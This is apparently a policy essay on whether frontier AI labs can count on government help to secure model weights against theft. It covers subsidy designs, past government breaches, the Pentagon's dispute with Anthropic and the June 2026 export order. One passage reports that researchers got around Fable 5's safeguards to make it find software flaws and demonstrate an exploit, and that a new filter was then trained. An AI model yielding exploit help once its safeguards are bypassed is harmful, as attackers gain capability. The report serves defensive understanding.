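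The next level of the policy worked much less well. It seemed to require protection against state attackers, and the employee saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years unless Anthropic paused development or put security ahead of nearly everything else. The urgency disappeared, and Anthropic seemed to face a choice between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would not meet the requirement. The company was also under pressure to conclude that new models were not yet capable enough to trigger the requirement, although the employee doesn't think this led to unreasonable judgements.

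Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic spent less because it expected the government to take over security. A single insider's account can't rule that out, and companies have little reason to admit it. But the account fits Brundage's explanation that labs hold back because they fear falling behind. If that is right, crowding out is mostly a future danger, which would become serious once the government offered enough help for a lab to plan around it.

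Better security might make the labs race harder. A lab gains less from being first if a rival is likely to steal its model. In the example with separate routes, government help raises the lab's chance of keeping its model to itself from 59 to 94 percent. That increases the expected value of an exclusive lead by about 60 percent, so the lab might take more risks to be first.

But weak security also gives a lab reasons to hurry. If it expects thieves to copy each model, it has to keep building better ones to stay ahead of the copies. A secure lead makes it possible to slow down, and Anthropic has promised to delay development in some circumstances if it has a clear lead. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. As long as the leading American labs are only months apart, each is probably racing mainly against the others, and protection from foreign spies would do little to change that. The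 objection applies more to competition between countries, where a government that feels sure of keeping its lead might push its labs to go faster.

### Help that leaves the company with a reason to spend

A government can avoid much of the crowding out by making security cheaper for the lab instead of doing the lab's share of it. Brundage wants governments to fund research on chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs, offer tax credits to chip makers that deploy them sooner, and consider their availability in future contracts. Governments could also pay for open, well-documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. In the example where each dollar of security costs another dollar in delays, tools that removed the delays would raise the lab's direct spending from $322 million back to $391 million, halve the risk, and leave the lab better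 off.

Labs will probably concentrate on whichever security tools the government makes cheap, so the choice of tools matters. Brundage thinks large joint projects should focus on protecting model weights, since people can too easily remember research secrets and pass them on. The Anthropic employee is less sure that protecting weights deserves priority over broader security improvements. A programme that paid only for exotic hardware could repeat the imbalance the employee describes, where limits on data transfer are good but routine security work is neglected.

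Tax relief is another way to lower the price of security. A proposal in the Stanford Economic Review would let businesses deduct all their cybersecurity spending in the first year instead of over several years. This is simple, but a lab with no taxable profit would gain little from it at first. It would also reward companies for money they would have spent anyway.

Matched funding gives the lab a direct reason to spend more, since the government pays only when the lab does. If the government paid half of the security bill in the first example, the lab would choose $461 million of security and the chance of theft would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. But the public would pay $230 million to raise security spending by only $69 million, because most of the money would replace what the lab was already spending.

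Matching only the spending above the lab's current level would be much cheaper. The government could pay half of every dollar beyond the first $391 million. The lab would still choose $461 million, because the next dollar would cost it the same as if the government matched all its security spending, but the public would pay only about $35 million. The baseline would be hard to establish. A lab that heard about the plan early could postpone purchases to lower its baseline, or relabel ordinary engineering as security afterwards. The government would need to see several years of accounts and choose a baseline from before it announced the plan.

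The government can also make its help conditional on a minimum standard. Suppose it offers to stop four out of five thieves, as in the first example, but only if the lab keeps up the protection that $391 million buys. The lab can then no longer save money by cutting its own protection, but it will still accept because the help reduces its expected loss from $100 million to $20 million. The chance of theft falls to 0.2 percent instead of staying at 1 percent. On these figures, the lab would accept a standard costing up to about $483 million, and meeting a standard that high would bring the risk below 0.1 percent. A legal minimum could do the same without the lab's consent.

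Anthropic's experience with its own targets is useful for setting such a standard. The standard should require new work but be achievable in the time allowed, or the lab may stop trying and look for reasons why it does not apply. It should also include tests in which outsiders try to steal something, because a lab given a list of approved products would be tempted to buy them and neglect everything else. The tests would have to cover ordinary office systems as well as the servers that hold the weights.

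The government also has to be willing to enforce the condition. If a lab with a dangerous model fails to meet it, withdrawing protection would make theft more likely, and most of the harm would fall on the public. The lab knows this, so it may not believe the government would withdraw protection. A better penalty would hurt the lab without exposing the model. The government could fine the lab, refuse it new contracts or charge it for help that other labs get free, while continuing to warn it about attacks.

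Some cost sharing can work without a detailed standard. According to the Cato Institute, the American terrorism insurance law of 2002 required insurers to pay the first part of any losses, up to the equivalent of 7 percent of their premiums in the first year. That limit was due to rise to 15 percent by the third year, and the government would cover most of the rest. A government that promised to compensate a lab for a theft could also leave the lab with a large first loss. But the law was designed for damage that insurers could measure and pay to repair. Compensating a lab for a stolen model would not undo the harm to other people, so the government has much better reasons to spend its money on prevention.

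How much help a government gives should also depend on how the company will react. Hickey and colleagues show that a government that can't subsidise private protection directly has a reason to provide more of the public protection that encourages private effort, and less of the kind that replaces it. For the labs, that would favour rapid investigations and warnings about specific attackers, which make a lab's own monitoring more useful, over running routine defences that a lab can afford. Holding back is risky, though, because the lab may not provide the missing protection itself. If a model is dangerous enough, a government may reasonably provide the protection anyway and accept that some of the benefit will go to the company.

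## How well governments have protected their own secrets

Handing part of a lab's protection to the government makes sense only if the government would do that part better. American agencies have far more experience with foreign spies than any AI company, but they have also suffered some of the largest known thefts of secrets. The table lists four well-documented cases and a recent one about which little is public.

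| Breach | Way in | Loss | Time unnoticed | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), 2014–15 | A contractor's stolen login | Background files on 21.5 million people | About 11 months | Login with more than a password |
| Edward Snowden's disclosures, 2012–13 | Already inside, as a system administrator | Up to 1.5 million NSA documents, by a congressional estimate | Roughly a year | Two-person approval for administrators; control of portable drives |
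| NSA hacking tools, published 2016–17 | Not public | Many of the agency's tools for breaking into computers | Possibly three years | Not public |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016–17 | Already inside, as a software developer | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | About 11 months | Separate administrator passwords; control of portable drives |
| CIA and ODNI system, November 2026 | Not public | Some unclassified information | Not public | Not public |

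### What the agencies lost

In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's personnel department, held the questionnaires from security-clearance investigations. Hackers stole them, and American officials blamed China. OPM had learned of one group of hackers in March and watched it for two months before expelling it on May 27. It missed a second intruder, who had entered almost three weeks before the expulsion and was using a contractor's login. A Homeland Security official told Congress that encrypting the files might not have helped, because the intruder had a valid login.

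Labs need the state more for vetting than for any other service, so this case counts against relying on it. If the labs' researchers applied for clearances, their answers about their private lives would go into a similar collection. A foreign intelligence service that stole it could work out whom to recruit or blackmail.

Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked for private contractors. After his leak, the NSA said it would require two administrators to act together on sensitive tasks, and it set out to reduce the number of privileged users. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who reports that Defense Department inspectors examined seven of about 40 reforms and found that the agency had no solid record of how many privileged users it had in June 2013. The agency had kept the count by hand in a spreadsheet that it no longer had.

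A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools, starting in August 2016 with files that dated from 2013. Shane, Perlroth and Sanger (2017), in *Security Breach and Spilled Secrets Have Shaken the NSA to Its Core*, describe how the group also correctly named a former member of the NSA's hacking unit, who had never disclosed having that job. Other attackers then used one of the tools in WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks in 2017 that disrupted hospitals, factories and ports. Much of the harm from the NSA's failure therefore fell on people outside the agency, as it would if a dangerous model were stolen. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind that tool a month before the group published it, which protected anyone who had installed the update, but nobody can disable stolen weights with an update.

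The CIA's internal review of the theft of files from its hacking unit found that the unit had put building new tools ahead of securing its systems, and that staff shared administrator passwords. The CIA learned of the theft only because WikiLeaks published the files. According to the review, the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them. A jury convicted a former CIA developer of the theft in 2022.

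The breach of November 2026 was much milder. It affected a system that searches public material, such as news and satellite images, for useful intelligence. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said that the breach did not involve classified networks (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the disruption was over. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that the hackers apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier in the year. That was one of several early signs pointing to China, but investigators did not know who was responsible.

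A security adviser told Starks that a spy could learn what the agencies are interested in from what their analysts search for. The adviser added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet. A lab that sells access to its models has the same problem.

Hackers also compromised a government network for sharing intelligence with police forces and private companies. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the network had been in use for more than two decades. Several proposals ask labs to report their weak points to the government, which would then need to protect its copy of those reports too.

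### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

At the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) hearing on June 11, Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, and used it to argue for compulsory testing of the most capable models before release. The four witnesses came from a trade association and three research organisations, so none could speak for the NSA.

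The Economist printed the quotation, and social media turned it into a story that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, regretted printing Warner's words without caveats. He thought it would be a mistake to read them literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". An American official then told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official said the work was part of an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks.

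The fullest account is the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, in which an official described tests that Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran together. Mythos found some flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

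This narrower version is more plausible than Warner's, though it comes from an anonymous official who may have wanted to play the result down. It is still bad news, because these are some of the government's most secure systems. But an authorised tester may start inside a network that a real attacker would first have to reach, and a competent defender ought to be looking for flaws this way. That month the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and the official told Joshi that the agency's testing teams could no longer use Mythos. A lab, by contrast, can normally use its own best model before anyone else, which gives it an advantage in finding its own flaws.

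### Secrets that governments have kept

Famous breaches make governments look worse at protecting secrets than they are, because agencies usually have good reasons not to announce the thefts they stop. About 1.5 million people were eligible for access to top-secret information in 2013, and very few are known to have leaked anything on Snowden's scale.

Classified networks also have much stronger protection than the systems OPM ran. They have no ordinary connection to the internet, and their users have passed a clearance investigation and work in guarded rooms. Among the cases in the table where the method of entry is publicly known, outsiders broke into unclassified systems, while insiders carried out the thefts from classified networks. This is roughly what one would expect if isolation keeps most hackers out.

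Isolation can fail, however. RAND's report on model weights says that malicious software entered the Defense Department in 2008 through a USB drive found in a parking lot at a base in the Middle East. It spread to classified networks, and the military needed about 14 months to clean it up. Schneier (2015), in *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents*, argues that we have to assume foreign states have penetrated classified networks too, because attacking a network is far easier than defending it. To illustrate the attacker's advantage, Schneier cites a former NSA deputy director who said that if computer security were scored like soccer, the score would be 462–456 after twenty minutes. The assumption is sensible for anyone defending a network, including the labs, but it is not evidence of any particular theft.

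A government can keep a secret from the public for decades and still lose it to a foreign government. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German military messages during the Second World War, and the public heard almost nothing about it until the 1970s. But one of those workers, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Secrecy of that kind would be close to useless for a frontier lab, because keeping a training method out of the newspapers matters little if a foreign intelligence service already has it.

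Britain's GCHQ did better at protecting an idea similar to an AI lab's research secrets. In the early 1970s its mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The idea is simple enough to explain in one conversation, yet GCHQ did not reveal its invention until 1997. Academics had worked it out independently by 1977, so secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of only a few years, though that would be an enormous lead for an AI lab.

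The NSA also kept its methods quiet for a long time before Snowden. *If the NSA has been hacking everything, how has nobody seen them coming?*, an essay on the leaked documents, notes that security specialists had barely heard of interdiction (intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer to tamper with it), even though many people in the security industry had worked for the agency.

Governments can sometimes keep even simple ideas secret among large numbers of people, partly because they have powers and habits that the labs lack. Former NSA staff can go to prison for describing what they did there. Most of the agency's work is also of no use to their next employer, whereas AI researchers who move to a rival lab are valuable because of what they learned at the last one.

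### Whether Google is already better defended

Some people think at least one AI company, Google, is already better defended than most of the government. Their case rests mainly on Google's response to a 2009 breach in which Chinese hackers stole some of its intellectual property. Google rebuilt its internal systems so that a computer no longer got access just by being on the office network. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to adopt much the same approach. Google also gave its employees physical login keys, and said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of their work accounts since early 2017.

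Google's admirers also point to its online release of *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. In 2014, hackers had wrecked Sony's network over the film and threatened cinemas that planned to show it. Google offered it anyway, with no visible harm to its own systems.

Sceptics find this last example weak because many parts of the American government could also withstand North Korea, and it is much harder to withstand every Chinese operation against a wide range of targets. They add that Google's 2024 safety framework for its most capable models put the company's normal security one step below the level that the framework roughly equated with RAND's SL3. The admirers answer that the controls the framework calls "industry standard" can be excellent or poor, depending on how carefully a company runs them. That is true, but outsiders can't see how carefully Google runs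 them.

Google has also had security failures since 2009. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA and GCHQ had been copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, which Google had not fully encrypted. The engineer who took its chip designs began uploading files in May 2022, and Google did not notice until December 2023. The NSA discovered Snowden's theft in less time, but only with the help of newspaper reports.

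Attacks that hit companies and agencies at the same time allow a fairer comparison. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network management program from SolarWinds, and used it to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the operation about nine months later while investigating a break-in on its own network. In 2023, by contrast, the State Department noticed that Chinese hackers were reading its email, which Microsoft hosted. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins, and Microsoft had not detected them. A government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate.

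These two cases suggest that the differences among companies, and among agencies, are at least as large as the difference between the two groups. Google's strengths are also weak evidence of how secure OpenAI or Anthropic is. Lohn described American AI developers as often "relative upstarts" that have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage and whose business relies on giving access to huge numbers of people. Such companies probably have more to learn from the government than Google does.

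### What this record can show

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many comparable secrets were kept or how many thefts remain undiscovered. Four major losses would be a terrible record for a government with ten such secrets and an excellent one for a government with 10,000. Most of the well-documented cases are about a decade old, and both agencies' defences and attackers have improved since then. Lohn warned that layers of imperfect defences, which work well enough against human hackers, may fail against an AI that keeps probing for gaps.

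Government protection could replace a lab's own security spending only if it were so reliable that the lab could relax its own security. That is hard to believe, because the NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools they had strong reasons to protect. These losses do not show that a lab would do better alone.

Those two losses are also a reason not to infer skill at defence from skill at attack. The stolen tools proved that both agencies were very good at breaking into other people's computers. But defence means keeping thousands of accounts, programs and drives in order every day, because an attacker can succeed with one opening. Staged attacks like those Nevo proposes can find openings, but someone else still has to close them.

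Much of the agencies' defensive experience also comes from places where security can take priority over speed. In November 2026 the NSA's classified internal network had outages for several days. Starks counted an NSA incident among the recent intrusions, but officials told the New York Times that a cyberattack had not caused the outage. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that it came from maintenance affecting the programming language PHP. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees one evening and staggered their arrival the next day, though a source said its classified work continued. A lab racing its competitors would be tempted to put off maintenance that could shut out its researchers for days. It also changes its software constantly and serves millions of customers, unlike most classified networks.

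Good advice from outside is not always enough either. Lohn told the US commission on China that most major past intrusions resulted from basic lapses, such as default passwords and logins that needed only a password. OPM's inspector general had warned the agency about its weak security for years before the theft and had recommended shutting down some of its systems, but the agency kept them running. A lab could easily ignore government experts in the same way, unless its managers were willing to spend the money and accept the disruption.

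## Whether help would come in time, last, and on what terms

Expert help is useful to a lab only if it arrives before a theft, lasts as long as the lab depends on it, and comes on terms the lab can accept. In 2025 and 2026 the American government cut cyber services that thousands of organisations relied on. It also spent most of 2026 in a legal fight with one of the labs it would be protecting.

### Slow to build, quick to block

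In February 2026, Anthropic complained that federal action on AI safety was slow. That complaint is now partly out of date, because four months later the president signed the executive order and the memorandum that offer the labs help with security. But the help has come slowly. The White House took 11 months to turn its July 2025 recommendation into an instruction, and another six months passed before the NSA publicly confirmed that it was working with the labs, though it may have started much earlier.

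The models changed faster than that. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By late August, OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar abilities, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Most ways of getting help from the federal government take longer than those four months:

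| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A law telling the NSA to write guidance on AI theft | Six months from bill to law, in 2025 |
| A top-secret clearance | About eight months for a typical case in early 2025 |
| Money for a new programme through the ordinary budget | Often more than a year and a half |
| Nevo's proposed programme to develop tools for SL5 | Two to three years |

The budget is slow because agencies send in their requests more than a year before the money becomes available. An agency that thinks of a new programme in December 2026 has probably missed the budget that starts in October 2027 and would have to aim for the one that starts in October 2028. Congress also usually finishes its spending bills late, and the stopgap budgets it passes in the meantime normally bar agencies from starting anything new. Congress can move faster in an emergency, as it did in 2020, when it approved $8.3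 billion to fight the coronavirus less than two weeks after the White House asked for money. But even emergency money would come too late for chips that a lab had already installed.

The government can act within days when it wants to stop something. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models three days after their release and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), gave the company 90 minutes to comply. This speed is not evidence that the government could protect a lab as quickly, because a restriction takes little more than a letter, while protection takes trained people, equipment and a budget.

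### When federal cyber services shrank

For about two decades, a centre called MS-ISAC gave American states, cities and school districts free warnings about hackers and help with responding to them. A nonprofit ran it, largely with federal money. CISA withdrew part of this money in March 2025 and the rest at the end of September. The nonprofit covered the shortfall for some months, at more than $1 million a month, then began charging for membership. About 18,000 member organisations had to pay, find another service or go without. A large state could afford the fee, but the small towns and school districts that had benefited most from the free service had the least money to replace it.

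A frontier lab could easily pay such a fee. It would have more trouble replacing a service that nobody sells, such as warnings based on intercepted messages.

On the day the centre's federal funding ended, Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks with the government or one another. During the gap, companies could still share warnings, often under existing contracts, but law firms advised them to check more carefully what they sent. Congress revived the law in November 2025, but only until the end of January 2026, and then extended it only to the end of September 2026.

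A government shutdown began the next day, October 1, and CISA planned to keep only 889 of its roughly 2,540 employees at work. Within about a day, cities lost a free service, companies lost legal protection, and CISA lost most of its available staff. A lab could not have relied on a warning service, legal protection and federal responders as backups for one another, because all three depended on Congress.

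CISA's problems went beyond the shutdown. In 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut almost $500 million from the agency's budget of about $3 billion, and the agency kept losing staff and leaders into 2026. CISA also lacked some of the tools it needed to understand the threat. In April 2026, the NSA and the testing centre CAISI had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

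CAISI has always been small (Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024), but the labs take its testing seriously. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in, and officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Anthropic kept working with CAISI that month. Outside researchers and businesses had the most to lose if it stopped publishing, because they had used its tests to compare American and Chinese models and would have to run their own.

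Some of the new help for the labs could disappear even more easily. A later president can cancel NSPM-11, the June memorandum on partnerships, without asking Congress, because it is a presidential instruction. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Laws are more durable, but they can expire, as the security rules for chemical sites did in 2023.

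### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the Pentagon demanded Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. According to the court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and prohibited its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic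 presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

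On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

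The courts gave Anthropic little quick relief. In March it asked the Washington court to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges refused in April, describing the risk to Anthropic as "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, and said they were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. A lab that lost government protection in a similar dispute might also have to wait months for a ruling. Going without protection would be much worse than losing sales for the same period, because someone could steal a model during the wait and a later ruling could not undo the theft.

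### The export order of June 2026

The second conflict began with the Commerce Department. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its more heavily filtered version, Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later, the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

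Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained the letter did not specify the national security concern. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, many weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small, though it says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

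On June 26, the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The episode lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation, without a court ruling on whether the order was legal.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was the first time the department had claimed that giving someone remote access to a model was an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software generally was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce could presumably send a similar letter to another lab.

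The order could also have weakened Anthropic's own search for flaws in its systems. For two weeks, until the exemption of June 26, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and some of them may well have worked on security. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's testing teams had lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders.

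### Protection from an opponent

Neither conflict ended all cooperation between Anthropic and the government. Axios reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos despite the designation. In June, Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use the model. These arrangements show that the NSA valued Anthropic's technology and that the company was helping the government, but they are weaker evidence about whether the government would protect the company.

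There is some evidence to the contrary. On September 8, while the Washington case was undecided, NSA and two other agencies published their warning about Chinese distillation of American models, including Claude. But agencies can more easily leave a lab out of a private briefing than out of a public warning, and NSPM-11 lets them choose which companies to help.

Losing government contracts could also cut a lab off from classified intelligence, because its employees need a government agency or another contractor to sponsor their security clearances. The Pentagon may have removed both kinds of sponsor for Anthropic when it cancelled the company's contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. A lab that receives classified warnings only through a defence contract could lose them over a dispute unrelated to theft.

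The company might also hesitate to accept help, because a serious security test would give the government a list of the company's weakest points at a time when government lawyers were arguing that the company could not be trusted. Officials may be equally wary of sharing secrets with a company they suspect of planning to disable its own product.

Even so, the government has a strong interest in keeping Claude's weights out of China, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's management. Officials would be reckless to ignore a theft in progress because of a contract dispute. A lab in Anthropic's position can probably rely on the FBI to investigate a spy, but it has much less reason to rely on routine services that an agency can quietly delay, such as vetting or technical advice.

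### What the agencies want in return

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One pointed out that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines, or borrowing a model for security tests. Running a copy on government machines carries the greatest risk of theft because it creates another set of weights to guard. The NSA would protect that copy well, but doing so would not make the original any safer.

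Under the voluntary testing programme in Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part, or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download.

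After the export controls ended, Anthropic offered more than the order asked for. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, its threat reports before publication, and a substantial amount of computing power for testing and research. It also promised staff to work with government testers and dedicated teams for shared government priorities. Staff and computing power are scarce. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its release by moving them from other teams. Government help may cost a lab little money but still take up the time of the engineers it most needs.

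The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. It also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, but this claim is hard to assess because the article does not name the models or its sources for it. Still, a lab that depended on the NSA for protection would find it harder to refuse a request to slow down a model.

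The same is true of requests about research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and they told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed.

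In their joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Some of the disagreement may be about wording, because an agency could ask for a pause in one field without considering that to be slowing AI.

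VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. If so, the government responded to weak lab security by asking for less research. Less research leaves less to steal, but the companies also lose what they would have learned, and defenders get less warning. The companies were responsible for the extra security for the findings they already had.

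### An agency that both defends and attacks

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and these two jobs sometimes conflict. If the agency finds a flaw in a widely used router, it can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone, including the labs. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on China, which leaves every American owner of the router exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

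American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it, and the few it keeps are likely to be among the most useful. The NSA reportedly used the flaw behind the WannaCry outbreak for more than five years before it warned Microsoft.

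The NSA's record in cryptography gives outsiders reasons to both trust and distrust it. In the 1970s it helped strengthen the federal Data Encryption Standard against an attack that academics had not yet discovered, but it also persuaded IBM, which designed the cipher, to accept a shorter key. Decades later it promoted a random number generator that many specialists came to believe contained a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withdrew the generator in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion.

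The conflict is sharper with AI labs because the NSA wants their products for both jobs. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency has been using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A lab that reports a new kind of flaw to the NSA can't be sure which side of the agency will use it more. And if the agency knows of a flaw in the lab's own equipment, it may have a reason not to tell the lab.

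This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the NSA also loses a great deal if China steals an American model that is good at hacking. Its spying and defensive missions therefore usually both give it reason to help secure the labs. Another agency could give the advice instead, but VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for weaknesses. CISA has no comparable spying mission, so its decline hurts the labs more than its size would suggest. A lab can take the NSA's advice and still pay independent specialists to check it.

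### Labs outside the United States

Foreign labs have even less reason to count on American help. Before the June order, Project Glasswing had given about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and British intelligence agencies said they could use the model through Britain's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic began to restore access to Mythos 5, the first approvals went to American organisations, and on June 30 the company was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. A French company such as Mistral that relied on an American model to find flaws in its systems could suddenly lose access to it.

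Google DeepMind has an American owner and a British headquarters, so it can seek help from both governments, but it could also be caught between them. If Commerce sent Google an order like Anthropic's, many of DeepMind's employees in London might need an American licence to use a model they had helped to build. Labs elsewhere in Europe would mainly depend on their own national agencies, and may also have to treat American intelligence as a possible attacker, since the United States has spied on its allies.

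Chinese labs may get closer attention from their government, but that attention also comes with conditions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. Such advice could reduce the risk of recruitment by foreign spies, but it could also isolate researchers from some of their peers.

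### Whether higher stakes make help more dependable

Someone who favors relying on the state could reply that most of these problems come from a period when officials did not yet take AI seriously enough. On this view, the government will have a stronger reason to protect models as they become more dangerous, and withdrawing that protection will become as unthinkable as leaving nuclear weapons unguarded over a budget dispute.

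Events in 2026 give this reply some support. The NSA kept using Mythos while its parent department was trying to remove Anthropic's products. The president put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force", and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. The discoveries in cryptography also prompted the agency to publish its warning about encryption sooner than the companies had expected.

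But higher stakes also make the government want more control. Fears about what Fable 5 could do led to the June order, which took the model away from defenders as well as possible attackers. If officials see a lab's models as a strategic weapon, they may protect the models very well but also decide who can use them, which foreign researchers the lab can employ, and what it can study. A company might reasonably pay for more of its own security to keep some control over those decisions.

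Government security services can also lose funding while the threat they address is growing. MS-ISAC lost its federal money less than a year after American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies. Governments guard nuclear weapons reliably partly because they own them and have had decades to build forces to guard them, whereas the labs' models are private property and the most dangerous ones may be only weeks old.

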